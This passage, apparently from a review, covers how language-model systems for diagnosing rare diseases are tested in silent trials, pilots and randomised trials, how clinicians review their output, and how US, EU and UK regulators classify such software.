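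Stored patient records make it possible to test a model on many cases. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) used the records of 39,375 emergency patients at one Greek hospital. A test of rare-disease diagnosis would be harder to run at that scale because someone would have to confirm each diagnosis by hand, whereas triage levels are already in the record.

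Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 on the records of 79 emergency patients at the Boston hospital that produced MIMIC-IV. They used each record as it stood at triage, at the first doctor's assessment and at admission. Two physicians judged whether each list of possible diagnoses included the right one or something very close, without knowing the list's source.

| Source of the list | Triage | First doctor | Admission |
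|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 65.8% | 69.6% | 79.7% |
| Physician 1 | 54.4% | 60.8% | 75.9% |
| Physician 2 | 48.1% | 50.6% | 68.4% |

This is encouraging evidence about the accuracy of a 2024 model, but 79 patients are too few for a safety test. Even if the model had missed no diagnoses, its true miss rate could still have been nearly 4%.

*Diagnosing Before the Answer* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger benchmark, built from 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain in MIMIC-IV. The best agent was right in only about half of the visits, and every model missed between 24% and 45% of the time-critical diagnoses. Results like these should stop a model from moving toward clinical use. The agents had to choose which tests to request, without a short list of possible diseases, which probably explains why they did so much worse than the models in Schwethelm and colleagues' 19-condition benchmark.

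### Silent trials

A silent trial avoids two weaknesses of testing on old records. Nobody knows the diagnosis when the system runs, so the notes can't reveal it, and the system has to work with whatever data the hospital's computers deliver at that moment. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial at a children's hospital, although the model predicted length of stay and was not a language model. The model ran on 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024. The software stored each prediction where clinicians couldn't see it, and the team checked accuracy month by month, which would have revealed a gradual decline.

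Few silent trials have tested language-model diagnosis, and none appears to have covered rare diseases. *ChatGPT-4 versus emergency physicians for walk-in ED patients* compared the model with doctors on 32 patients who received their usual care in early 2024. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned prospective study in Rwanda using recordings of real consultations between patients and community health workers. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* notes that silent trials have no formal guidance, and the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* describes an international project that is writing some.

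One problem with this design is that rare diseases can take years to diagnose. A quarter of the patients in Faye and colleagues' survey waited more than five years for a diagnosis, so a six-month trial would end before many patients had one. Correct suggestions that had not yet been confirmed would look like false alarms. The team should follow patients for years if it can, and ask specialists to review any suggestion that nobody has tested.

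The second is ethical. If a silent system had named adrenoleukodystrophy when the boy was four, hiding that from his doctors for three years would have been indefensible. A trial therefore needs a clinician outside the treating team who reads the output promptly and can alert the treating team to a dangerous, treatable disease. The researchers should analyse patients with such alerts separately, because the system may have influenced their care.

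A silent trial also tests only the situations that happen to occur. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* argues that such trials can catch changes in the data and problems with hospital software, but that developers should also deliberately test cases near the limits of what guidelines cover.

### Supervised pilots

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most careful pilots so far. AMIE, a Google system, questioned 100 adults by text chat up to five days before an urgent appointment at a Boston primary care clinic, then listed possible diagnoses for the patient and the doctor. A physician watched every conversation live and had to step in if there was a risk that someone would come to harm, serious distress, or potentially harmful advice,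 or if the patient asked to stop. After the first ten patients, the team paused recruitment and reviewed all the data.

The supervisors never had to stop a conversation, though they made clarifications or corrections three times. For the 98 patients who saw their doctor, reviewers read the medical record eight weeks later to find the final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, or something very close, in 90% of cases, and the first on its list matched in 56%. Evaluators who didn't know which plan was whose rated AMIE's and the doctors' plans as similarly safe, but found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective.

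These results provide very little evidence about how often AMIE would miss a dangerous condition. There were no safety stops in 100 conversations, but the true rate could still be about 3%, and the clinic had already excluded anyone who needed emergency care. The pilot also excluded patients who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint or did not have English as their main language. AMIE worked only from conversation, without new laboratory results or scans, and 98 clinic patients would include only a few people with any rare disease.

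Halfway through, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses were slow. They expected little loss of quality. If a system removes diseases from a list, the developer should repeat the retrospective test after changing the model, because the new model may miss different diseases.

Pilots can also show that a safe system isn't useful enough. *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system*, conducted in a hospital emergency department, found that the system fitted safely into the department's work but doctors used it less and less over four weeks.

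### Randomised trials

Only a randomised trial can show whether patients do better. The largest so far followed the Kenyan review, in the same network of clinics. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a language model that commented on their notes. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged the main outcome, which was treatment failure within 14 days.

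| Outcome | With the model | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial found no clear benefit. Independent reviewers linked none of the deaths or admissions to the model. However, the interval for deaths and admissions combined ran from 70% lower odds to 94% higher, so the trial can't rule out a serious increase in harm. The researchers estimate that detecting modest differences in such rare events could take more than 100,000 patients.

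Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the model's most urgent alerts and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Reviewing alerts requires far fewer patients than counting deaths, so it is useful as an early warning.

MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports on a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical diagnosis. The model made doctors faster at diagnosing rheumatic diseases but no more accurate.

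A trial for rare diseases would need a different design from the Kenyan trial, because few patients in ordinary clinics have an undiagnosed rare disease and 14 days is too short. It could recruit people whom specialists are already investigating and measure the time to a confirmed diagnosis. It should also count invasive tests among patients who turn out not to have a rare disease, because a system could speed up some diagnoses by recommending a biopsy for everyone.

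### What the reporting guidelines require

Three guidelines cover different stages of this work. One of them, STARD-AI, applies to studies of diagnostic accuracy. Sounderajah, Guni and Liu (2025) introduced it with 36 colleagues in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. Researchers must state what the system is for and where it fits into clinical work, how they chose patients and established the correct diagnosis, and how they dealt with missing or unclear results. They should also describe their datasets and any checks for bias.

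TRIPOD-LLM, a reporting guideline with 19 main items and 50 subitems, applies to most medical studies of language models. In *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to report the model's exact version, the date its training data end, the prompts, the settings and the scoring method. Without these details, nobody can repeat the test or judge whether the cases were in the model's training data.

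The DECIDE-AI reporting guideline covers the first small studies in live clinical care and has 17 items specific to AI and 10 general ones. Researchers have to describe the users and their training, how often users followed the system's advice, any errors or harm, and any changes to the system during the study, such as the change of model in the AMIE pilot.

All three set standards for reporting but not for safety, so a study can follow every item even if its system misses a third of dangerous diseases. A hospital considering a system for rare diseases should also ask for the drop rate and a description of every dangerous miss.

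## Clinician review of the model's list

Most plans for using these systems in hospitals have a doctor check the list before anyone acts on it. In experiments, doctors with a model's help have usually found more correct diagnoses than doctors without it, but fewer than the model found alone. Doctors often followed the model's advice when it was wrong.

Wrongly removed diseases are the hardest errors to catch, because the list gives the doctor nothing to compare with the patient.

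### RareLens with 23 physicians

Chen and colleagues also gave the 371 rare and 916 common cases from outside RarelensBench to 23 physicians from 10 hospitals. Two physicians handled each case, one with the system's help and one without. The assisted physician read the case and formed a first impression, then could choose to view the RareLens output before submitting a final answer.

A rare case counted as a complete success only if the answers were right at five stages in a row: flagging a possible rare disease, listing the right disease in the top five at the first visit, ranking it first after the test results, suggesting a suitable treatment, and predicting at least one of three aspects of the outcome. For three of these stages, the table shows the share of the 371 rare cases in which every answer up to and including that stage was right.

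| Stage | RareLens alone | Physicians with RareLens | Physicians alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as possibly rare | 78.4% | 56.9% | 36.9% |
| Right disease in the top five at the first visit | 52.3% | 32.4% | 7.0% |
| Right at every stage | 21.3% | 10.0% | 0.8% |

The unaided physicians' 0.8% is three patients. It is a poor measure of how well they interpret test results, because they had failed to flag 93% of the cases as possible rare diseases before any results arrived. Their main difficulty was thinking of a rare disease at all. Among the rare cases they flagged, they listed the right disease in about 19%, compared with 57% for assisted physicians and 67% for RareLens.

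With help from RareLens, 47.4% of wrong answers at the first-visit diagnosis became right and 4.8% of right answers became wrong. These rates compare answers from two different physicians, so some answers would have differed even without RareLens. The 4.8% rate is also very uncertain because unaided physicians had only about 26 right answers at this stage. It is probably one case out of 21, and the true rate could be above 20%.

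The flagging stage gives a better estimate of harm because it includes all 1,287 cases. At that stage, help corrected 49.8% of the physicians' wrong answers and made 7.3% of their right answers wrong. The physicians had far more right answers than wrong ones before getting help, so these rates amount to roughly 150 answers corrected and 70 made wrong.

The score for complete success also leaves out false alarms, because it covers only rare cases. RareLens alone had a false-alarm rate of at least 15% in this comparison, while the physicians' reported accuracies imply a rate of about 8% or less, with or without help. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 patients at a clinic have a rare disease. RareLens alone would flag about 39 of them and at least 145 other people. Assisted physicians would flag about 28 of them and 70 others. The physicians would miss 11 more patients but spare about 75 people an unnecessary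 investigation, which some hospitals would prefer.

Chen and colleagues suggest that assisted physicians did worse than the system on rare cases because people tend to distrust a machine that contradicts them and to stick to their first idea. The study measured neither tendency. Viewing the output was optional, so some physicians may not have looked at it.

### Why the gains differ between studies

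Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that physicians got almost no benefit from using GPT-4. They randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work through up to six cases in an hour, with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal reference sources. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

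McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, found a large benefit from model assistance on 302 difficult published cases. Two clinicians from a group of 20 read each case and listed diagnoses without help. One then revised their list using search engines and reference works. The other could also use an earlier version of AMIE, the Google system in the Boston pilot.

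| Study | What the score measures | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Rare cases right at every stage | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |
| Goh and colleagues | Points for written reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| McDuff and colleagues | Right disease in the top ten | 33.6% | 51.8% | 59.1% |

The choice of cases probably explains much of the difference. A model helps most when its list includes a disease the doctor hadn't considered. Goh and colleagues left out exceedingly rare diseases, and their physicians already earned 74% of the points without the model. The other two studies used cases that doctors usually got wrong.

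How doctors received the advice probably mattered too. RareLens gave them a finished list, whereas the physicians in Goh and colleagues' trial had to write their own prompts, and 29 of the 50 used language models less than once a month. GPT-4 scored 92% with a prompt that the researchers had refined. That score came from only three runs on six cases, under a scoring system that rewards thorough written answers, so it probably overstates the model's lead in diagnosis itself.

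Doctors can also improve an answer just by thinking about it again. Li and colleagues (2026) studied physicians using a model to diagnose rare orthopaedic diseases. They warn that their results may reflect memory because the physicians saw the same cases twice in one day. McDuff and colleagues' search group helps separate this effect from the model's. The group's accuracy rose to 44.5%, so a second look with ordinary tools accounts for a good part of the gain.

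Revising a list can also remove the right disease. In the AMIE group, 73 lists gained it and 11 lost it, while in the search group 37 gained it and 12 lost it, so such losses are not specific to AI. With AMIE, the doctors' lists became more accurate but also longer, growing from a median of six diseases without help to eight.

The doctor's experience also matters. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, had 28 physicians each diagnose five cases of rare blood disease. The physicians answered first without help, then after seeing ten diagnoses from OpenAI's o1, and finally after reading the model's reasoning. Doctors who were not blood specialists improved significantly after seeing the list, but the specialists, who had started well ahead, did not. With the list, the groups no longer differed significantly, but each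 had only seven physicians, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

In all three studies in the table, the model alone beat the doctors who used it. This fits a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that Chen and colleagues cite, in which people working with AI were on average less accurate than the better of the two alone.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer over the evidence or one's own correct judgement. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of this bias in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult GPT-4o on six invented cases. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received some with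 deliberate, serious errors. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult the model.

Patel reports in the newsletter *AI-Rx* that three of the six cases contained errors and that the mean score was 73.3% in the group with flawed advice and 84.9% in the other. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them were about 23 points lower in the group with flawed advice. Training and the freedom to ignore the model were not enough to protect participants from the errors.

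Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested whether the format of the advice matters. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans, and either no advice or GPT-4's advice in one of three formats. The last column shows how often a radiologist gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model. Where the column gives a range, the rate depends on whether the model's explanation was also wrong.

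| Format of the advice | Model's first answer correct | Change in radiologists' accuracy | Agreed with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five, with reasons | 65% | +2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

This result matters to anyone building a system around a ranked list, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the model was right more often when it reasoned step by step. Step-by-step reasoning still did better in an analysis that adjusted for this, but it had no significant advantage in another analysis that used only cases where every format was equally right or wrong. A radiologist can also make the same mistake as the model without being influenced by it, and the three formats were wrong on different cases.

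The radiologists who received a ranked list agreed with a wrong diagnosis at least as often when its explanation was also wrong. They apparently did not use the explanation to check the diagnosis.

The study of blood diseases is weaker evidence of automation bias than it appears. When o1's list omitted the right disease, physicians' answers hardly ever improved, and Yu and colleagues conclude that such lists can mislead. But this lack of improvement is expected, because a list can't help physicians by suggesting a disease that isn't on it. The main analysis combined answers that stayed the same with answers that got worse, and only the answers that got worse could show that the list did harm. Physicians rated the wrong lists as less useful, but they gave these ratings after learning the true diagnosis.

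Showing the model's reasoning did not solve the problem in that study, and explanations made little difference in an older trial of image models. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians given systematically biased predictions were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

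### Confirming suggestions in a laboratory

In all these experiments, the doctor's opinion was the last check. OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes a stricter process, from a study published in *NEJM AI* in June. Researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI reanalysed 376 cases that specialists had been unable to solve, using OpenAI's o3 Deep Research model:

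1. The model received the patient's HPO terms and a filtered table of genetic variants, sometimes with doctors' notes. It proposed the most plausible genetic cause and gave its evidence.
2. At least two members of the team reviewed each suggestion, using the criteria that clinical laboratories use to classify variants.
3. If the suggestion held up, a certified laboratory confirmed the variant.
4. The patient's clinical team gave the result to the family.

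This produced 18 diagnoses, or one for about every 21 cases reviewed. Seven of them had already been made elsewhere but were missing from the records the team had. The other 11 were new, or one for about every 34 cases reviewed. The number of cases reviewed per diagnosis ranged from 10 for children with neurodevelopmental conditions to 100 for sudden unexpected deaths.

The model took six to ten minutes per case, according to ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026). The study didn't measure how long the reviewers took or how much time they spent on false leads. If two people each needed half an hour per case, one diagnosis would take about 21 hours of expert time. That could be worthwhile for a family that has waited decades, but few hospitals could do it for every patient.

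Clinicians should need far fewer reviews per diagnosis for patients whom specialists haven't already investigated. JMIR reports that ThinkRare, an algorithm that searches for overlooked patients at a children's hospital in Ontario, has led to 21 new diagnoses with a success rate of 70%. If that rate is the share of followed-up patients who received a diagnosis, the hospital followed up about 30 patients.

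One case shows why reviewers shouldn't reject a suggestion just because it isn't in the data. The model proposed that a child with early psychosis was missing part of chromosome 22, although the variant table didn't list the deletion. It had connected a run of poor-quality readings on that chromosome with the child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems. Further sequencing confirmed the deletion, which a reviewer could reasonably have dismissed as invented.

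The process protects well against false diagnoses but much less against missed ones, because nobody orders a confirmatory test for a disease that the model didn't suggest. Both the model and the reviewers may have overlooked a diagnosis in some of the other 358 cases. The reviewers also used the model's confidence scores to decide which suggestions to focus on, so they may have given less attention to a correct suggestion with a low score.

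### When review lowers accuracy

A doctor reviewing the model's list can notice that a result belongs to another patient, or know something that was never recorded. In the RareLens study, physicians assisted by the system also raised far fewer false alarms than the system did. In the *NEJM AI* study, most of the suggestions were unproductive, but review and laboratory confirmation yielded 18 reliable diagnoses from them.

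The argument against clinician review is that a doctor who can correct a model can also overrule it when it is right. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) raises this possibility as models improve. To illustrate with invented figures, a doctor might correct 60% of a model's errors but overturn 10% of its right answers.

| Right before review, of 1,000 patients | Errors corrected | Right answers overturned | Right after review |
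|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 120 | 80 | 840 |
| 950 | 30 | 95 | 885 |

The same doctor improves the weaker model and makes the stronger one worse. If a is the model's accuracy, c the share of errors the doctor corrects and w the share of right answers the doctor overturns, review raises accuracy only when:

c × (1 − a) > w × a

With these figures, the doctor's review stops helping once the model is right more than about 86% of the time. A hospital can estimate c and w from a pilot, but it should do so separately for rare diseases, where the model is probably less accurate.

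Review may still be worthwhile even if it lowers average accuracy, since the 30 corrected errors might include most of the dangerous ones. A hospital could also limit the harm by letting doctors add diseases freely but requiring them to cite a result when they remove one. If the clinicians in McDuff and colleagues' study had kept all of AMIE's candidates and added their own, at least 59.1% of the lists would have contained the right disease, compared with the actual 51.8%. The lists would have been longer, so keeping every candidate suits a stage when missing a disease is worse than ordering another blood test.

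### Doctor first or model first

If the doctor answers first, the hospital has an independent opinion to compare with the model's, but the doctor may then defend that opinion. If the model answers first, the doctor may never form an independent view, but the model can suggest questions and tests while there is still time to act on them.

The RareLens, AMIE and blood disease studies all had the doctor answer first, and none tested the reverse order. Chen and colleagues think their physicians might have gained more if the model had helped gather information from the start. This is plausible, but their study can't show it.

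A reasonable compromise is for the doctor to enter a few diagnoses before opening the model's list. The software can then highlight the diseases that only the doctor or only the model listed, which takes less time to review than two full lists. Entering diagnoses first would be too slow in an emergency, when a warning about a dangerous, treatable disease should appear immediately.

### Showing what the software removed

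A reviewer can catch a wrongly removed disease only if the screen shows that it was there. In the earlier example of an image model missing the abnormal signal on the boy's MRI, an ordinary list would no longer show adrenoleukodystrophy. A more useful display would be:

| Candidate | Before | After | Result responsible | Who read it | Test still available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoimmune Addison's disease with a separate brain illness | 50% | 98% | "No white matter abnormality" on MRI | Image model only | Adrenal antibodies |
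| Adrenoleukodystrophy (removed) | 50% | 2% | Same | Image model only | Very long chain fatty acids |

The second row tells the doctor that one unchecked reading removed a serious disease and that a blood test could still detect it.

Showing every removed disease would overwhelm the reader, since the models behind RareLens proposed an average of 26.7 different diseases per case at the first visit. The software could show only the diseases that the latest result removed and any dangerous, treatable ones, and show the rest on request. The display could also point out findings that don't fit a diagnosis, which Goh and colleagues suggest might make models more helpful to doctors. Nobody appears to have tested such a display on rare diseases, so a developer should compare it with an ordinary list in a simulation before relying on it.

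### Whether the stated reason is the real one

A display like this helps only if the result it names caused the change. A language model can write a convincing explanation that had no influence on its ranking. In an extreme example, models in Asadi and colleagues' experiment described scans that nobody had given them.

The design of RareLens creates this problem. Eleven language models each propose diagnoses and explain them. A separate program then ranks the candidates, using features such as how many models proposed each disease, how highly they placed it and how confident they were. An explanation may cite the boy's cortisol and be medically sound, but the disease could rank first because nine models proposed it rather than because of the cortisol.

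A developer can test an explanation by changing the evidence:

1. Remove the result that the explanation cites, and run the case again several times.
2. Check whether the candidate moves by more than it does between unchanged runs.
3. Put the result back and remove one that the explanation doesn't mention.
4. Compare the two effects.

If the explanation for removing adrenoleukodystrophy from the list is a normal MRI, the disease should return when the MRI result is deleted from the case. If it doesn't, something else was also keeping it off. This check can miss a real influence when two results overlap, because either one alone may be enough to remove the disease. The developer should then delete both together.

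Programs that calculate the ranking explicitly, such as LIRICAL, avoid the problem, because the likelihood ratios they display are the numbers they multiplied.

### Checking a scan reading

A generalist can check whether a scan belongs to the right patient, whether its date makes sense, and whether the model's account agrees with the radiologist's report, but would struggle to judge the image itself. Even radiology trainees misread more than half of Datta and colleagues' difficult images. A family doctor would probably do worse, and so would lack the expertise to overrule a model that reported a normal splenium.

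Review matters most when the model's user is not a specialist. In the blood disease study, non-specialists gained the most from a model's list, but they also have the least knowledge to detect its mistakes. If no radiologist has read the scan, the software should label the model's reading as unconfirmed and not use it to remove a disease from the list. A hospital without a radiologist on site could send the images to one elsewhere, or order a blood test that answers the same question.

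### Requiring a named person to sign off

Whatever the law requires, a hospital should record who accepted the removal of each disease taken off the list and which result they relied on. A single signature for the whole list would not show this. In the boy's case, a radiologist would sign for the MRI reading, and his treating doctor would sign for the decision to stop looking for adrenoleukodystrophy. Without the radiologist's signature, the disease stays on the list.

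Doctors who have to approve dozens of lists a day may start signing off without reading, so a signature doesn't prove that anyone checked. The hospital can test for this with simulated cases, some with planted errors and some without. The error-free cases are needed because a reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting everything. A reviewer who catches only 4 of 20 planted errors provides little protection, and the hospital should change the display, the workload or the reviewer before it lets the system remove diseases from real patients' lists.

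## Regulation and monitoring in use

In the United States, diagnostic software that needs no government review can become a regulated medical device if it also accepts scans as input. The European Union and the United Kingdom treat nearly all such software as a medical device, whatever its input.

### The US exemption

Section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts some decision support software from the rules for medical devices. Under the text that GovInfo publishes, a software function has to meet four conditions:

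1. It isn't intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from an in vitro diagnostic device (one that tests samples such as blood), or a pattern or signal from another measuring system.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional. A tool for patients doesn't qualify.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

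*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these conditions. The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with small corrections on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows which software the agency intends to regulate.

The ban on laboratory signals covers only the electrical or light response inside the analyser, which is how FDA defines a signal. FDA treats the finished result, such as a potassium of 4.0 mmol/L, as medical information. It also treats a radiologist's report on an MRI as medical information, though the MRI itself is an image.

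### Three versions of one tool

Suppose a company sells doctors a tool that ranks rare diseases, in three versions.

| Input | Probable US status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and typed laboratory values | Not a device, if doctors can review the basis and the use isn't urgent | Typed results are medical information, and a ranked list counts as a recommendation |
| The same, plus radiology reports | Not a device, on the same conditions | A radiologist has already interpreted the scan |
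| The same, plus the scan itself | Device | The software analyses a medical image |

The FDA lists as a medical device any software that ranks possible diagnoses based on the size, shape or appearance of an abnormality in an image.

A developer may be able to keep part of that version exempt. Under the statute, FDA may not regulate an exempt function merely because it shares a product with a device function, although the agency may consider how one affects the other. FDA accepts a summary of the output of a legally marketed image-analysis tool as medical information, so a hospital could, in principle, pass the findings of an authorised image reader to an exempt ranking tool. Splitting the product this way doesn't help if the image reader has no authorisation.

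In its 2026 revised guidance, the FDA says it won't enforce device rules against software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnosis, provided that a professional reviews and finalises the summary. In AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, a commentator named Lotter says that the earlier guidance would have made this software a regulated device.

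The first version closely matches another of FDA's examples, a differential diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. The software may list several diseases, or only one if the alternatives are "highly improbable". A ranked list meets the third condition, but a single diagnosis does not, so software that gives only one is technically a device. FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules when only one answer is clinically appropriate. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency can withdraw this policy.

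Narrowing a list can therefore weaken a tool's legal position. Software that cut the boy's list to Addison's disease alone would depend on FDA's discretion, and would qualify for it only if adrenoleukodystrophy were highly improbable. A prediction set with 80% coverage wouldn't show that adrenoleukodystrophy was highly improbable, even if the set contained only one disease.

### Unclear inputs

Repeated results are harder to classify. FDA defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements, but accepts that one sample and continuous sampling are ends of a continuum. It treats software that estimates the size of a heart attack from a day's series of troponin readings as a device, but exempts software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood panel and suggests fluids. Software that interprets two ACTH results taken months apart is probably exempt, but a developer who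 gives the model a full series of results should check whether the exemption still applies.

FDA counts a list of sequence variants as a pattern, even after filtering, so a tool that reads exome data, as DeepRare does, would be a medical device. Software that uses a typed genetic finding can be exempt. FDA's exempt examples include software that uses a patient's *BRCA1* status from the medical record, so a laboratory report of a harmful *ABCD1* variant is probably an acceptable input too.

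FDA generally accepts test results as medical information when the doctor uses the test in line with its FDA-required labelling. But many laboratories develop their own tests for rare diseases, and these may have no labelling that FDA has reviewed. It is unclear how this would affect a tool that relies on blood tests for very long chain fatty acids. The developer can ask FDA for a formal opinion before launch.

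### Urgent decisions and reviewing the basis

The fourth condition is the hardest for a language model to meet. FDA recommends that developers identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and validated the algorithm, and show doctors any missing or unexpected patient data. In one of FDA's examples, a tool that reads mammography reports and suggests follow-up counts as a device because its developer doesn't adequately disclose the inputs, the independence of the test data or the variables that most influenced the recommendation.

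A company that builds on someone else's model usually can't describe the training data in detail. The model's written reasons may also have had little to do with how it ranked the diagnoses. At a public briefing recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the agency's Aneesh Deoras said a language model can meet the condition if it sufficiently enables independent review, but he had no specific usability test to recommend. So although the first two versions of the tool have acceptable inputs, their regulatory status is uncertain until someone shows that doctors can check the list of diagnoses.

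The urgency of a decision can determine whether software counts as a device. FDA considers that a doctor making a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's output, and that automation bias is worse under pressure. An alarm for stroke or sepsis is a device even if the software reads only text. Deoras added that an acute care setting doesn't by itself make software a device.

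A clinician has time to review a list of possible diagnoses for a boy whose skin has been darkening for months. A warning that the same boy may be in adrenal crisis, a life-threatening lack of cortisol, leaves little time for review, so software that gives it would probably count as a medical device. Developers should still include such warnings if patients need them, and accept regulation of that function.

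FDA can also remove the exemption from a type of software that is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. It must first publish its evidence and a proposed order, and allow at least 30 days for comment.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law has no equivalent exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can review. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnostic decisions is at least class IIa, so an independent body must assess it before sale. It is class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm, and class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. All three versions are devices, and a tool that might remove adrenoleukodystrophy from a list of possible diagnoses could well belong in a class above IIa.

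The type of input can still determine which regulation applies. A tool whose output depends largely on laboratory results may fall under the separate In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation. This could apply to the first version, while the version that reads scans would more likely come under the Medical Device Regulation.

The EU's AI Act adds duties, including risk management, logging and human oversight, for AI that needs independent assessment as a medical device or a safety component of one. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as 2 August 2028. A month later, it also proposed simplifying the device regulations. Developers planning a launch should check the consolidated texts for the dates and classes in force.

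In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 also cover software with a diagnostic purpose, so all three versions are probably medical devices there. They derive from older EU directives, which put much decision support software in the lowest class, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. The regulator, the MHRA, has planned to move more software into higher classes. Tighter rules on monitoring devices after sale took effect in June 2025. Northern Ireland follows the EU device regulations.

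### What regulators have authorised

According to MedTech Dive, the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component by September 2026, but none used generative AI. Therefore, no language model had US authorisation to rank rare diseases from laboratory results and scans.

Some companies have an FDA breakthrough designation for their products, which gives them closer contact with the agency during development but doesn't permit sale. MedTech Dive lists designated tools that draft chest X-ray reports and one that analyses pathology images with clinical data. Harrison.ai, the company behind Harrison.Rad, announced a designation for its report-drafting software in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). All of these tools could supply findings for a list of possible diagnoses, but the designations don't show that they do so safely.

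Prof. Valmed has clearance in Europe for medical diagnosis, a broader use than drafting a report. Its trial was in rheumatology, so it provides little evidence about rare diseases in general.

### What to record after launch

Trials before launch can't include every disease, scanner or laboratory method, so a hospital needs a record from which it can reconstruct each mistake. For every run, it should store:

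- the exact input, with units, reference ranges, dates and scan numbers
- the version of the model, the prompt and any other software in the chain
- the full list before and after each new result, including removed diseases
- what the doctor accepted, restored or ordered
- the final diagnosis, its Orphanet code and the date of confirmation

The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Six months is far too short for diseases that can take years to diagnose. Hospitals should keep these logs longer where privacy law allows.

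The most important measures are the drop rate and the number of extra tests the software caused, especially invasive tests in patients who had no rare disease. Counting extra tests requires a comparison with similar patients seen before launch, because doctors would have ordered some of the tests without the software.

The hospital should rerun a fixed set of local cases before any change to the model, prompt, scanner or laboratory assay. If an outside company hosts the model, the contract should fix the version and require notice of updates. For devices, the FDA can approve a plan for specified future changes, so the developer doesn't need a new application for each one.

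In the US, unlike device makers, makers of exempt software don't have to report serious malfunctions. A hospital that buys the text-only version should therefore put reporting and monitoring duties in the contract.

### Why dropped diseases come to light late

When a language model wrongly removes a patient's disease from the list of possible diagnoses, the correct diagnosis is delayed because nobody orders the test that would confirm it. Patients whose disease stayed on the list are diagnosed sooner, so they make up most of the cases in early monitoring figures.

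Suppose an update raises the true drop rate from 2% to 10%. In the next six months, the tool handles 120 patients whose rare disease was on their first list. It keeps the right disease for 108 and removes it for 12. The table shows invented figures for how many of these patients have a confirmed diagnosis at each later date.

| Time since the update | Confirmed, disease kept | Confirmed, disease removed | Apparent drop rate |
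|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 65 | 1 | 1.5% |
| 2 years | 95 | 5 | 5.0% |
| 5 years | 105 | 10 | 8.7% |

After six months, the new version looks slightly better than the old one, although it is five times worse. The figure is still too low after five years.

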